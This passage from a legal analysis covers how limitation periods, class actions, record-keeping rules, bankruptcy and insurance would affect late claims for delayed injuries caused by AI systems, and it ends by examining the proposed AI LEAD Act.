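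Doctors generally owe patients honesty about their treatment, so if the hospital in Case B discovered the overdose in 2030 and did not tell the patient, many courts would treat its silence as concealment. The developer of the planning model has no doctor-patient relationship with him.

In England, a defendant's silence can more easily extend the time to sue. In *Canada Square v Potter* (2023), a lender had sold a customer insurance with her loan in 2006 without telling her that more than 95 per cent of the premium was its own commission. She sued in 2018. The UK Supreme Court held that deliberately withholding a fact counts as concealing it, even if the defendant has no duty to disclose it. A developer that considered telling users about a bad test result and decided not to might therefore lose the protection of the ordinary time limit. But under the Limitation Act, even deliberate concealment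 does not extend the ten-year long-stop on strict liability claims.

For decades, American cigarette companies publicly disputed the dangers of smoking while their own research pointed to them. Stuart Hess, a Florida smoker, died of lung cancer in 1997, and his widow sued Philip Morris for fraudulent concealment. Fraudulent concealment can be a claim for damages as well as a reason to pause the time limit for suing. Florida's twelve-year repose period for fraud reached back to May 1982, and the jury found that Hess had relied on the companies' deception before that date but not after it.

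An appeal court held that the repose period barred the fraud claim, but Florida's Supreme Court disagreed in *Hess v. Philip Morris* (2015). It counted the period from the defendant's last act of concealment, and the tobacco companies had continued to mislead the public well after 1982. A company that keeps up a deception can therefore delay the end of its own repose period, at least for a fraud claim in Florida.

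The states' case against Meta contains similar evidence. An internal Meta presentation from 2019 described addiction as common on Instagram. In 2021 the head of Instagram told Congress that he did not believe research suggested the company's products were addictive. The judge found enough evidence for a jury to decide whether such denials were untrue. Another judge has let young users in California sue Meta for fraudulent concealment. A public denial is far more useful to a late claimant than an unpublished report, because she can cite the denial as an act of deception.

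Even proof that the developer lied might not save the claim of the woman in Case A. Suppose the developer's own study linked childhood use to adult illness in 2029, but the developer told reporters in 2035 that no such link existed. If New York law dated her claim from 2027, her deadline passed in June 2037. The lie did not cause her to miss it, because she was well until 2040 and had nothing to sue over before then. A woman of the same age who had been depressed since she was 17 would have a better argument, because she could say that she suspected the chatbot but gave up after reading the denial.

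### Waiting for a class action

In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. A judge then decides whether the case can proceed as a class action, which may take years. Anyone who waits for that decision before suing risks missing their own deadline.

In *American Pipe & Construction v. Utah* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Utah's class action had paused the time limit for every member of the proposed class. Utah had accused pipe manufacturers of fixing prices and sued for itself and other public bodies in May 1969, eleven days before the time limit expired. In December the judge ruled that the class was too small. Eight days later, more than sixty towns, water districts and other local bodies asked to join the lawsuit. They were in time because the eleven remaining days started to run only when the judge rejected the class.

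The Court reasoned that without a pause, every class member would have to file separately as a precaution, which would defeat the purpose of a class action. The manufacturers had also known since May who was likely to sue them and why. The Court later extended the rule to class members who file their own lawsuits, but in *China Agritech v. Resh* (2018) it refused to let class members use the extra time to start another class action.

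*CalPERS v. ANZ Securities* (2017) decided that this pause does not apply to a repose period. CalPERS, California's public pension fund, had bought securities that the investment bank Lehman Brothers issued in 2007 and 2008. A class action begun in 2008 covered its losses, but CalPERS sued separately in February 2011 and later left the class. Federal securities law bars such claims three years after the offering. That period had ended before CalPERS filed its separate suit, so the suit was too late.

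Justice Kennedy, who also wrote *Waldburger*, held for a five-justice majority that CalPERS had sued too late. He reasoned that the pause in *American Pipe* came from the courts' general power to relax deadlines in fairness, and that judges could not use that power to extend a repose period set by Congress. Justice Ginsburg dissented again. She wrote that the defendants had known about the claims since 2008, so CalPERS's suit did not surprise them. She expected the ruling to cause some people who relied on a class action to miss the deadline, and to lead better-advised investors to file separate suits as a precaution.

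A variation on Case B illustrates her concern. Suppose another patient treated with the same model develops cancer in January 2036. His state has a two-year limitation period and a ten-year repose period, and its courts follow both decisions. In June 2036 someone files a class action that covers him, so he waits. In September 2038 the judge refuses to certify the class. He still has nineteen months of his limitation period left, but the repose period ended in March 2037, and he needed to file his own case before then.

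State courts also make their own rules on whether a class action pauses the time limit for state claims. In *Maestas v. Sofamor Danek* (2000), Tennessee's Supreme Court refused to pause the limit while a class action was pending in another jurisdiction's courts. In *Jolly*, the DES case, the Supreme Court of California warned that injured people should not normally rely on a class action to protect their own claims, because judges rarely certify classes in mass injury cases. Each victim's exposure and medical history are different, as they would be among chatbot users.

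Many mass suits are not class actions. The federal social-media cases, for example, are separate lawsuits that one judge manages together before trial. One child's lawsuit does not pause another child's time to sue, and neither does a test trial. Lawyers sometimes negotiate tolling agreements like the one between Meta and the states, but someone without a lawyer is unlikely to have such an agreement.

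A class action pauses people's time to sue only for the kind of claim it makes. Bernard and Hendrix report that a proposed class action against OpenAI began on 13 October 2026. A user who later developed a psychiatric illness could not safely assume that this case had paused her time to sue, even if she was in the class, unless the complaint covered injuries like hers.

EU law offers somewhat more protection. Under a 2020 directive, a consumer body's pending collective lawsuit for compensation must suspend or interrupt the limitation periods of the consumers it covers. The rule refers to limitation periods, so a developer would argue that it does not stop the ten-year expiry period.

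### Contracts that cut the time to sue

Online terms of service sometimes require users to bring any claim within a short period, such as a year. American courts often enforce these clauses if the shorter period is reasonable and no statute forbids it. In *Heimeshoff v. Hartford Life* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a three-year limit in a disability insurance plan, although the three years began before the claimant was allowed to sue. She still had about a year left when the insurer finished reviewing her claim.

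A contractual deadline that passes before anyone could notice the harm is harder to defend. In *Moreno v. Sanchez* (2003), a home inspector's contract gave his clients one year from the inspection to sue. They found defects he had missed and sued shortly after the year ended. A California appeal court refused to enforce the clause because it would have taken away the discovery rule and because home buyers depend on an inspector's expertise to find hidden faults. A chatbot user could argue that she depended on the developer in much the same way.

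Some states have statutes that restrict contract clauses shortening the time to sue. Florida does not enforce them, and Texas generally rejects periods of less than two years for suits on a contract. Michigan's courts used to enforce short limits in standard employment forms almost automatically, but in *Rayford v. American House* (2025), the state's Supreme Court told them to check whether the limit is reasonable when an employee had no chance to negotiate it.

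Suppose the chatbot's terms in Case A gave users one year to sue, counted from the event that harmed them. The girl would have another way to avoid this clause because she was 11 when she accepted the terms. In most states a minor can cancel a contract, and California lets her do so before she turns 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. In 2040 she would have been an adult for six years. The developer would argue that this was too late, and she would answer that she had no reason to think about the contract until she fell ill.

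She might also have to give up the whole contract. In *E.K.D. v. Facebook* (2012), a federal court in Illinois held that minors who continued to use Facebook could not reject its clause on where to sue while keeping the benefits of the service. That reasoning applies less strongly to someone who stopped using a chatbot years ago. The AI LEAD Act, a bill before Congress, would restrict terms that waive users' rights.

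The patient in Case B and the worker in Case D probably never accepted the developer's terms, although the hospital and the factory did. A clause setting a one-year limit on suing might stop the factory from recovering its own losses, but it would not normally bind an injured employee who was not a party to the contract.

In Europe, a contract clause that shortens the time to sue should not defeat a strict liability claim. The new EU directive forbids contract terms that limit or exclude a firm's liability to an injured person, and Britain's Consumer Protection Act has a similar ban. A court would probably treat a shorter deadline as a limit on liability, even if the developer argued that it was only procedural, because a user who sued after the deadline would recover nothing.

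## Claims in time that still cannot be proved or paid

Suppose the patient in Case B lives in the EU, learns in 2043 that an overdose probably caused his cancer, and sues long before his outer limit of March 2052. He still needs evidence of what a planning model did in 2028, a rule that makes the developer liable for it, and a developer or insurer with money to pay him, and he may have none of these.

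### Records that expire before the claim

Article 18 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to keep technical documentation, which describes how they designed, trained and tested the system, for ten years after release. High-risk systems include most AI in medical devices and models that score people's credit. These systems must also log events automatically as they run, but Articles 19 and 26 set a minimum of only six months for keeping the logs. Other laws, or the system's purpose, may require longer.

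The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It does not appear to have changed either period, but it postponed some of the Act's deadlines, as ECIJA's *The European Parliament and the Council approve the Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) explains. The high-risk duties now start in December 2027 for systems such as credit models, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market when its duties start is exempt unless its developer later changes the design significantly. The planning model in Case B came out in March 2027, so the Act's record-keeping rules may never apply to it.

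Even if they did apply, the logs of a treatment in 2028 could be gone by early 2029 and the documentation by March 2037, six years before the diagnosis. Medical-device law is a little better for the patient, because its ten-year retention period starts when the manufacturer supplies the last device of that type. If the developer sold its last copy in 2032, it would have to keep the documentation until 2042, still a year before the diagnosis.

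The hospital's own files may last longer. German law, for example, requires clinics to keep radiation treatment records for 30 years. Those records should show the dose the patient received, and another specialist could say whether it was too high. But they might not show whether the model proposed that dose or a staff member typed it in, and the patient needs to know that to sue the developer.

A companion chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so the woman in Case A cannot count on either kind of record. In Case C, American rules require a lender to keep a credit application for 25 months after telling the applicant the result. A bank that refused the applicant on 1 March 2027 could destroy his file in April 2029, almost five years before the audit. The worker in Case D has the best evidence of the four, because the code that injured him is probably still on the factory's machine.

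### Rerunning a decision from 2028

An expert trying to find out in 2043 why the model chose its dose would want to run it again. The expert would need the exact weights from 2028 and the surrounding software, including any later step that adjusted the model's output. They would also need the patient's original scans, the clinic's settings, and a computer that can still run fifteen-year-old programs. The technical documentation does not solve this problem, because the AI Act requires it to describe the system but does not require a working copy.

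With a chatbot, the expert would also need the system prompt and the whole conversation, because each reply depends on both. A chatbot's wording is also partly random, so one rerun would prove little about what the girl in Case A read in 2027, though a thousand reruns might show how often that version gave a dangerous reply.

Developers routinely retire old models and have no general duty to keep them. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly. The promise is useful, but it lasts only as long as the company exists and doesn't cover users' conversations.

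Courts can order a firm to preserve evidence, usually once someone has sued or is likely to, so a person who will fall ill in 2040 cannot ask for such an order in 2027. In the *New York Times* case, a judge ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI was free to delete new chats again that September.

The new EU product liability directive offers a partial remedy. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. But the duty covers only evidence "at its disposal", so the presumption probably would not apply to a developer that lawfully deleted its logs in 2029. The patient would then have to rely on another provision, which lets a court presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult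 and the claimant shows that the defect or link is at least likely.

Privacy law, however, favors deleting records that later claims may need. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its data became the main dispute over the sale of its business. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that state attorneys general wanted every user to have a chance to delete their data before the sale. The company now says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or the associated data. If nobody else keeps those chats, a child who used the service in 2024 and falls ill in 2037 may be unable to prove what its chatbots told her.

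The models themselves could also be destroyed. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, notes that deleting chats does not remove what a model learned from them. He cites orders in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy models built on improperly obtained data, including data about children. Such an order protects children's privacy, but it also destroys the product that a later claimant would want an expert to test. A court could prevent some of this loss of evidence by having a neutral custodian keep a sealed copy for use only in litigation.

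### When science could not have revealed the defect

Even with complete records, a claimant can lose if the manufacturer proves that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. This is called the state-of-the-art defence, or development-risks defence. The test is objective, so a developer cannot rely on its own ignorance if accessible research elsewhere had already revealed the problem.

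The defence matters most for slow harms, because an illness that takes thirteen years to appear also takes at least that long to study. Late evidence makes a claimant's delay easier to explain but her case harder to win. Suppose the first good evidence that childhood chatbot use can cause illness in adults comes out in 2039. Under a discovery rule, the woman in Case A could cite that date to show that she could not have known the cause any earlier. The developer could equally cite it to show that no scientist could have known in 2027.

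She might have an answer under the new directive if the developer still ran the chatbot on its own servers in 2039, because scientific knowledge counts for as long as the product stays within the manufacturer's control. The developer would reply that knowledge from 2039 could not have protected a child in 2027. Her reading fits the directive's wording, but a court may be reluctant to hold a firm liable for harm that nobody could have prevented.

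The defence is weaker in Case B. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), 114 people had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions in England. The blood service knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period it had no test to show which bags were infected. The High Court rejected the defence because the risk itself was known. Developers already know that a planning model can produce a wrong dose, so on that reasoning the difficulty of finding one error would not excuse them. The same reasoning applies to bugs in AI-written code.

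Where the claimant lives can also matter. Finland and Luxembourg removed the defence under the 1985 directive, and the new directive lets countries keep such rules. American states have their own versions of the defence. In California, a manufacturer is not liable for failing to warn of a risk that the best scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed.

### When nobody can name the manufacturer

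A claimant may be able to prove that a type of product harmed her without knowing who made the one she used, as Christine Jolly found with DES. Under the California ruling she had waited for, *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), each manufacturer would pay damages in proportion to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills the claimant's mother took.

New York's highest court went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989). It divided liability by each company's share of the national market and refused to let a company out of the case merely because its pills could not have been the ones the mother took. The judges wanted each company to pay for the risk it had created for the public as a whole.

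In both states, a company pays the claimant's damages multiplied by the company's market share. The table shows the payments for damages of $1 million, assuming that Firm C can prove its pills were the wrong colour and that the California court leaves the other firms' shares unchanged.

| Firm | Market share | Pays in California | Pays in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $400,000 | $400,000 |
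| B | 25% | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| C | 10% | Nothing | $100,000 |
| Firms that have closed | 25% | Nothing | Nothing |
| Claimant receives | | $650,000 | $750,000 |

The surviving firms do not have to make up the missing quarter. California's court confirmed this in 1988, in *Brown v. Superior Court*.

Under the formula, a firm will often pay for an injury it did not cause, but the errors even out over many cases. If 1,000 women each suffer $1 million of harm and Firm C made a tenth of the pills, it probably caused about 100 of the injuries, or $100 million of harm. Under New York's rule, it pays $100,000 to each of the 1,000 women, which also comes to $100 million.

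That reasoning depends on every pill being equally dangerous, but AI models vary in how dangerous they are. Suppose one companion chatbot has 800,000 users and makes one in 10,000 ill, injuring 80 people. Another has 200,000 users and makes ten in 10,000 ill, injuring 200. By market share, the first developer would pay 80 per cent of the damages after causing 29 per cent of the injuries. A court could adjust the shares for risk, but someone would first have to measure how dangerous each old model was. New York's highest court refused to apply market-share liability to handguns in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), partly because guns are not identical products.

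The rule would fit better if several apps ran on the same open-weight model and the fault lay in the shared weights. This arrangement is realistic. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that Character.AI cut costs by further training open-weight models instead of building its own. But each firm's extra training and instructions could change the risk, and a claimant who traced the fault to the shared weights would know who had published them.

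Market-share liability may also be needed less often for AI than it was for DES, because an app, unlike a pill, usually leaves an account, an email or a payment record. A woman who tried six chatbots at age 11 and remembers none of their names might still need market-share liability.

### A developer that goes bankrupt

Character.AI's bankruptcy gives an early idea of what late claimants may find even when they know whom to sue. The company filed on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities", among other things. Megan Garcia's case, one of several brought by families, had already been settled, and Jones reports that it ended in October.

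The company filed under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a business keep operating while a court supervises its rescue or sale. At an auction in December, a new company, Smirks and Pangs, won the chatbot platform with a bid of over $32 million, of which $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid another $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. Neither deal is final, and the court has scheduled a hearing on both for 7 and 8 December.

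Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code allows the company to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, and the company asks for this to the fullest extent the law permits in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). People with claims against the old company can then recover money only from the sale proceeds, while the buyer gets the app, the brand and the models without the lawsuits. *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the first offer covered all the models and their weights but only "certain specified liabilities".

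The contract that followed is more explicit. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it requires a court finding that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale closes. The buyer signed it in November, when its offer was $10 million, and the final order may differ. A good reason for such terms is that buyers pay more for a business without old lawsuits attached, so existing creditors may recover more. But a child who used the app in 2024 and is still well gets no benefit from the higher price unless somebody sets part of it aside for her.

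There may be little money to set aside. The two bids total about $52 million, not all of it in cash, and the company reported nearly that much debt in October. It was losing $8–9 million a month as of August, and its lawyers and any secured lenders get paid before injured users. Even a small risk of injury could produce claims that exceed the money available. By March 2025, Americans had created more than 21.6 million accounts, over 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18, according to the states' filing that Bot Mutiny describes. If one in 10,000 of those declared minors eventually proved an injury worth $1 million, the claims would total about $210 million, roughly four times the value of both bids, though no evidence supports that injury rate.

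If an AI developer cannot pay, a claimant might look for a solvent defendant, such as the deployer, which may have to pay instead. Families suing over Character.AI's chatbots also sued Google.

### People who are not ill yet

Bankruptcy law has its own rule for when a claim arises, and that date can be much earlier than the start of the limitation period. Mary Van Brunt bought building materials in 1977 from Grossman's, a home-improvement chain. Grossman's went bankrupt in 1997, and doctors diagnosed her with mesothelioma in 2007. In *In re Grossman's* (2010), the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Delaware's bankruptcy court held that such a claim arises when the product exposes the person to harm. Van Brunt therefore already had a claim in 1997 that the bankruptcy could wipe out, ten years before she knew she was ill.

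The court also required that ending her claim be fair, which depended on matters such as whether she had received adequate notice and whether anyone had represented people like her. A healthy child who used Character.AI is in much the same position. Under *Grossman's*, she may already have a claim in the 2026 bankruptcy, even though a notice on the company's blog would mean nothing to her and, under a rule like California's, her time to sue might not start until 2040.

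Other courts have refused to enforce free-and-clear sales against people who had no fair chance to object. General Motors sold its business to a new company in 2009, when some of its cars had a faulty ignition switch. In 2016 a federal appeals court let many owners sue the new company because the old one knew or should have known about the switch and had not told them. In *Grumman Olson* (2012), a court in New York let a driver sue the buyer of a truck manufacturer's business over an accident years after the sale. She could not have objected to the sale because she had not yet been hurt and nobody knew who she was. The worker in Case D could use that argument if the code's developer sold its business in 2030. The buyer could still argue that it never took on the old company's liabilities, a question of state law.

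A court can address this problem by appointing a future claims representative, a lawyer who negotiates for people who have been exposed but have not yet fallen ill. The published accounts of Character.AI's case mention an ombudsman for users' privacy, but no such representative. Bot Mutiny found nothing in the early filings about how the company would treat the lawsuits against it. If the court approves the sale and the money goes to current creditors, a representative appointed later would have little left to negotiate over.

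### What asbestos trusts pay

Asbestos bankruptcies produced the most developed system for paying people who fall ill later. Johns-Manville, the manufacturer in the *Wilson* case, went bankrupt in 1982. Its reorganisation plan created a trust to pay present and future victims, and in return barred asbestos lawsuits against the reorganised company. In 1994 Congress wrote a similar arrangement into the Bankruptcy Code. Under it, the court must appoint a representative for future claimants, and the trust must be able to treat present and future claimants in substantially the same way.

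A trust sets a value for each disease and then pays a fixed percentage of it, so that early claimants do not take all the money. The percentage is roughly the trust's money divided by the total value of the claims it expects. A trust that has $100 million and expects $800 million of claims would pay 12.5 per cent. If the expected claims doubled, the percentage would fall to 6.25.

Manville's trust began by paying claims in full in 1988 and almost ran out of cash within two years. It later cut payments to 10 per cent of each claim's value, and eventually to about 5 per cent. At a rate of 5.1 per cent, a claimant receives $17,850 for a mesothelioma claim that the trust values at $350,000. In 2011 the U.S. Government Accountability Office found that trusts paid between 1.1 and 100 per cent of a claim's value, with a median of 25 per cent.

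An AI developer could not simply copy this system, because the 1994 provision covers only asbestos. Courts have approved trusts for other products, such as the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive that injured thousands of women. But a trust also needs money and a forecast of future claims. Manville had a profitable business and large insurance policies, and researchers could estimate future cancers from decades of data on exposed workers. Character.AI has always lost money, and nobody knows how many of its users will become ill, if any do. A representative would have to bargain on behalf of people whose injuries are still hypothetical, against creditors who are already owed money.

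### Which year's insurance pays

Insurance can outlast the company that bought it. Many asbestos victims were paid from decades-old policies, and in Britain a 2010 statute lets a claimant sue an insolvent firm's insurer directly. Whether a claimant can recover money this way depends on the type of policy.

An occurrence policy covers injuries that happen while it is in force, whenever the victim sues. A claims-made policy covers claims brought while it is in force, usually provided that the mistake happened after an agreed date. General liability insurance is mostly occurrence-based, while technology firms and hospitals often buy claims-made cover for professional mistakes. A firm that closes can pay for extra time to report claims under a claims-made policy, but the extension rarely lasts more than a few years.

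The table assumes that each developer had insurance from 2027 to 2030 and then closed.

| Case | Occurrence policies | Claims-made policies |
|---|---|---|
| A: use in 2027, illness in 2040 | Pay only if the injury began in 2027 and a psychiatric illness counts as "bodily injury" | Do not pay |
| B: overdose in 2028, cancer in 2043 | Pay if the radiation injured the patient in 2028, but not if his injury began with the tumour | Do not pay |
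| D: code installed in 2027, accident in 2039 | Do not pay, because nobody was hurt before 2039 | Do not pay |

Insurers and asbestos companies fought for years over when a slow disease legally occurs. Some American courts chose the years of exposure, and others chose the year when symptoms appeared. In *Keene v. INA* (1981), a federal appeals court held that every policy in force from the first exposure to the diagnosis covered the disease. The patient in Case B would have a good argument under the exposure rule or *Keene*, because radiation damages cells at once. The woman in Case A would find it harder to show that a conversation injured her in 2027, and many American courts do not treat purely psychological harm as bodily injury.

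Insurers have also begun to exclude AI from their policies. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of business policy, which would exclude almost any claim arising from the use or development of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The Verisk exclusions would probably apply to a companion chatbot and might apply to AI-written code, but a model that only calculates a radiation dose or a credit score may not count as generative.

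Some insurers, however, have begun to cover AI risks. Since 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London have offered a policy through a company called Armilla that covers losses when an AI system performs badly. A firm may therefore be able to buy cover, but claimants have no control over whether it does. Under an occurrence policy, the wording from the year of the injury governs later claims. If the developer in Case A accepted an AI exclusion in 2027, it would still apply when the woman sued in 2040, even if every insurer had stopped using such exclusions by then.

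## Arguments over longer limits and the reforms proposed

A longer time limit gives a late claimant the chance to sue, but it cannot restore deleted logs or a bankrupt company's funds. Legislators have to decide whether that chance justifies the burden on defendants. The case for longer limits has three premises: some harms surface only after the usual limits have ended, the victims could not have sued sooner, and firms take less care to prevent harms they will never have to pay for.

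### Acting before the evidence exists

Asbestos, DES and radiation have caused diseases that appeared years after exposure. Delayed injury from AI is still a prediction, so an opponent of longer limits can fairly ask legislators to wait until someone documents a case.

If legislatures wait for proof of harm before lengthening the limits, claims may expire first. If a chatbot released in 2027 makes some of its child users ill as adults, researchers may not establish this before 2040. By then, a ten-year repose period would have ended every claim over the 2027 version, and in some states the legislature could not revive them. If the illness never appears, a longer limit will have cost developers some insurance premiums and data storage. This difference seems a good reason to lengthen the limits early, as long as the premiums are modest.

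Insurers have doubts about longer limits because they would have to set a price in 2027 for claims that could arrive in 2050. But most large developers already carry this risk. California and New York have no repose period for products, so a company with users in every state faces late claims even if Tennessee bars them. For such a company, Tennessee's ten-year limit mainly determines whether Tennesseans can bring late claims too. A small firm that sells in only one state gets more certainty from such a limit.

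### Old evidence and hindsight

The second premise is hard to dispute in Cases A, B and D, because nobody can sue over an illness or an accident that hasn't happened yet. But evidence can deteriorate even when the claimant could not have sued sooner. In 2043 the hospital in Case B may be unable to find the physicist who approved the treatment plan in 2028, and without her it may not be able to explain why she accepted the dose.

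Missing evidence usually hurts the claimant first, since she has to prove her case. Much of the evidence about an AI system is digital and survives until someone, usually an employee of the developer, deletes it. Developers can delete their files safely once the time limit has passed, so a longer limit gives them a reason to keep the files longer. However, a longer limit will not preserve an engineer's memory of why the team rejected a safer design.

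Jurors who know that something went wrong can misjudge even good evidence. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, people considered whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter of those asked to decide before any flood thought it should. More than half of those told that a flood had followed thought the city had been negligent not to pay. Telling people to beware of hindsight made no significant difference.

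This problem also arises one year after an accident, so it does not count only against late claims. It may be worse for AI, though, because methods change so fast that normal practice in 2027 could look reckless to a jury in 2043.

### How many injuries would come too late?

The benefit of a longer limit depends on how long injuries take to appear. Suppose the delay between using a product and falling ill follows an exponential distribution, so that a person who will eventually fall ill, but is still well, has the same chance of falling ill in each coming year. If the average delay is *m* years, the share of injuries that appear more than *T* years after use is exp(−*T*/*m*). With an average delay of 15 years and a limit of ten years from use, exp(−10/15), or about 51 per cent, of injuries appear after the limit.

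| Average delay | Used at release: after 10 years | Used at release: after 25 years | Used five years later: after 10 years | Used five years later: after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 14% | 1% | 37% | 2% |
| 15 years | 51% | 19% | 72% | 26% |
| 30 years | 72% | 43% | 85% | 51% |

In all four columns, the limit runs from the product's release, as most repose periods do. Someone who starts using the product five years after release has only five of the ten years left.

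A 25-year limit would allow almost every claim that a ten-year limit excludes if the average delay is five years, but it would still exclude at least two in five claims if the average delay is 30 years.

Choosing a limit requires knowing how the delays are distributed as well as their average. Radiation rarely causes a solid tumour in the first few years, whereas an exponential distribution makes short delays the most common. If every cancer instead took between 10 and 20 years to appear, with the same average of 15, a ten-year limit would exclude all the patients and a 25-year limit would exclude none.

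Nobody knows the average delay before injuries from AI appear, or how those delays are distributed, so no data could have shown that the EU's 25-year limit was the right length.

### What a distant claim is worth today

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley support the third premise in the Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary of their bill, the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. They write that AI companies often design systems without safety in mind because they want to reach the market quickly. If so, the prospect of paying damages in the 2050s may not slow them down. A firm that earns 10 per cent a year on its money needs to set aside only about $92,000 today to pay $1 million in 25 years.

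In this example, the delay model assumes that each injury costs $1 million, the average delay is 15 years and everyone uses the product from its release. Under a ten-year limit, 49 per cent of victims can sue, and the developer's expected cost per injury is about $330,000 in today's money. A 25-year limit lets 81 per cent sue but raises the cost only to about $404,000. Removing the outer limit would add about $7,000 more.

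The longer limit would therefore let two-thirds more victims sue, but it would increase the developer's financial incentive to be careful by less than a quarter. At a rate of 3 per cent, the increase would be nearly half. Managers who expect to leave the company by 2040 may care even less about late claims than these figures imply.

So the third premise is the weakest of the three. But the same arithmetic weakens the defendants' complaint about cost, because a liability too distant to change a developer's behaviour usually adds little to its costs. The better reason for a longer limit is fairness to the injured person, who has done nothing to cause the delay.

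### The AI LEAD Act

U.S. Senators Durbin, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. The bill would create a federal claim against AI developers for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about a product, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. It defines an AI system broadly enough to cover most software that makes or supports decisions. The harms it covers include financial loss and mental distress as well as physical injury, so all four invented cases could come under it.

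Under Section 303, a claimant has four years to sue after she discovers, or with reasonable care should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. The bill has no repose period. The table assumes that the claimants learn the cause on the dates shown and could not reasonably have learned it earlier.

| Case | Harm and cause discovered | Last date to sue |
|---|---|---|
| A: psychiatric illness | 2040 | 2044 |
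| B: second cancer | 2043 | 2047 |
| C: wrongly refused loan | March 2034 | March 2038 |
| D: injury from faulty code | 2039 | 2043 |

The applicant in Case C would gain the most compared with present law, because his federal credit claims expired in 2032 and the EU directive does not cover his loss. He would still have to prove that the developer was careless or that its model was defective.

The time limit does not run while a claimant is under 18, or while a mental illness or intellectual disability leaves her unable to make decisions about her legal rights. The second pause could matter in Case A because the injury is itself a psychiatric illness, but the woman would need to show that it left her unable to make those decisions, which most depression does not do.

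The bill leaves some doubt about what a claimant has to discover. The patient in Case B might learn in 2043 that radiotherapy caused his cancer, and in 2046 that a planning model had set too high a dose. If "the cause of the harm" means the radiotherapy, he has until 2047 to sue. If it means the model's error, he has until 2050. *Kubrick* supports the earlier date, because the time limit in that case started to run before the veteran knew that anyone had made a mistake.

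Section 303 also pauses the four-year limit from the filing of "a complaint against a developer or deployer" until final judgment in that case. This presumably refers to the claimant's own complaint. On that reading, the patient could sue the hospital in 2044 and add the developer later without the deadline expiring in the meantime. Read literally, however, the provision might let one user's lawsuit pause the deadline for every other user, which would go much further than the rule for class actions. Congress should specify which meaning it intends.

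Other sections deal with obstacles that a longer limit leaves in place. Section 201 makes contract terms unenforceable if they waive a right or unreasonably limit liability. A clause giving chatbot users one year to sue would probably be unenforceable. Section 302 can make a deployer liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The hospital in Case B might then have to pay for a bankrupt developer's mistake. The rule is less useful to the woman in Case A, because the company that made her chatbot also ran it.

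Under Section 501, the bill would apply to every lawsuit filed after it becomes law, even if the harm or the conduct came earlier. It would therefore cover a chatbot released in 2024, whereas the new EU directive excludes products released before December 2026. In *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns that applying the bill retroactively raises questions of due process and fairness.

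The Supreme Court has both upheld and rejected laws that impose liability retroactively. In 1976 it let Congress make coal companies pay benefits to miners with black lung disease who had left the industry before the law passed. In 1998, in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel*, it refused to let Congress make a company that had left coal mining in 1965 pay for retired miners' health care. A developer that still runs its chatbot would have a weaker objection than a company that had left the business decades earlier.

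### Would it override state repose periods?

In Tennessee, a developer would argue that the ten-year repose period still applies because the bill does not mention repose. *Waldburger*, in which the Asheville owners lost because a federal rule did not cover repose periods, gives this argument some support.

But the two federal laws work differently. The Asheville owners were suing under state law, and Congress had changed only one part of the state's time limits. The Court's summary, which FindLaw reproduces, describes the federal rule as an exception to the general rule that state time limits apply. The AI LEAD Act would create a separate federal claim with its own deadline. A state cannot normally use its repose period to end a claim that Congress created and set a deadline for.

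Section 304 overrides state law only where it conflicts with the bill, and the four-year limit applies only to the new federal claim. Neither provision requires Tennessee to hear a state product claim after ten years. The worker in Case D could therefore sue under federal law in 2039, but he would have lost his state claim in January 2037. A sentence in the bill exempting the federal claim from state repose periods would remove most of the doubt about that claim.

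The question is theoretical for now because the bill has not become law. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* shows that the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* records no votes on it, though two more senators, Peter Welch and Angus King, joined the bill in March 2026. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If this one does, Hawley or someone else would have to introduce it again, because Durbin is leaving the Senate.

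### Other proposals in Congress

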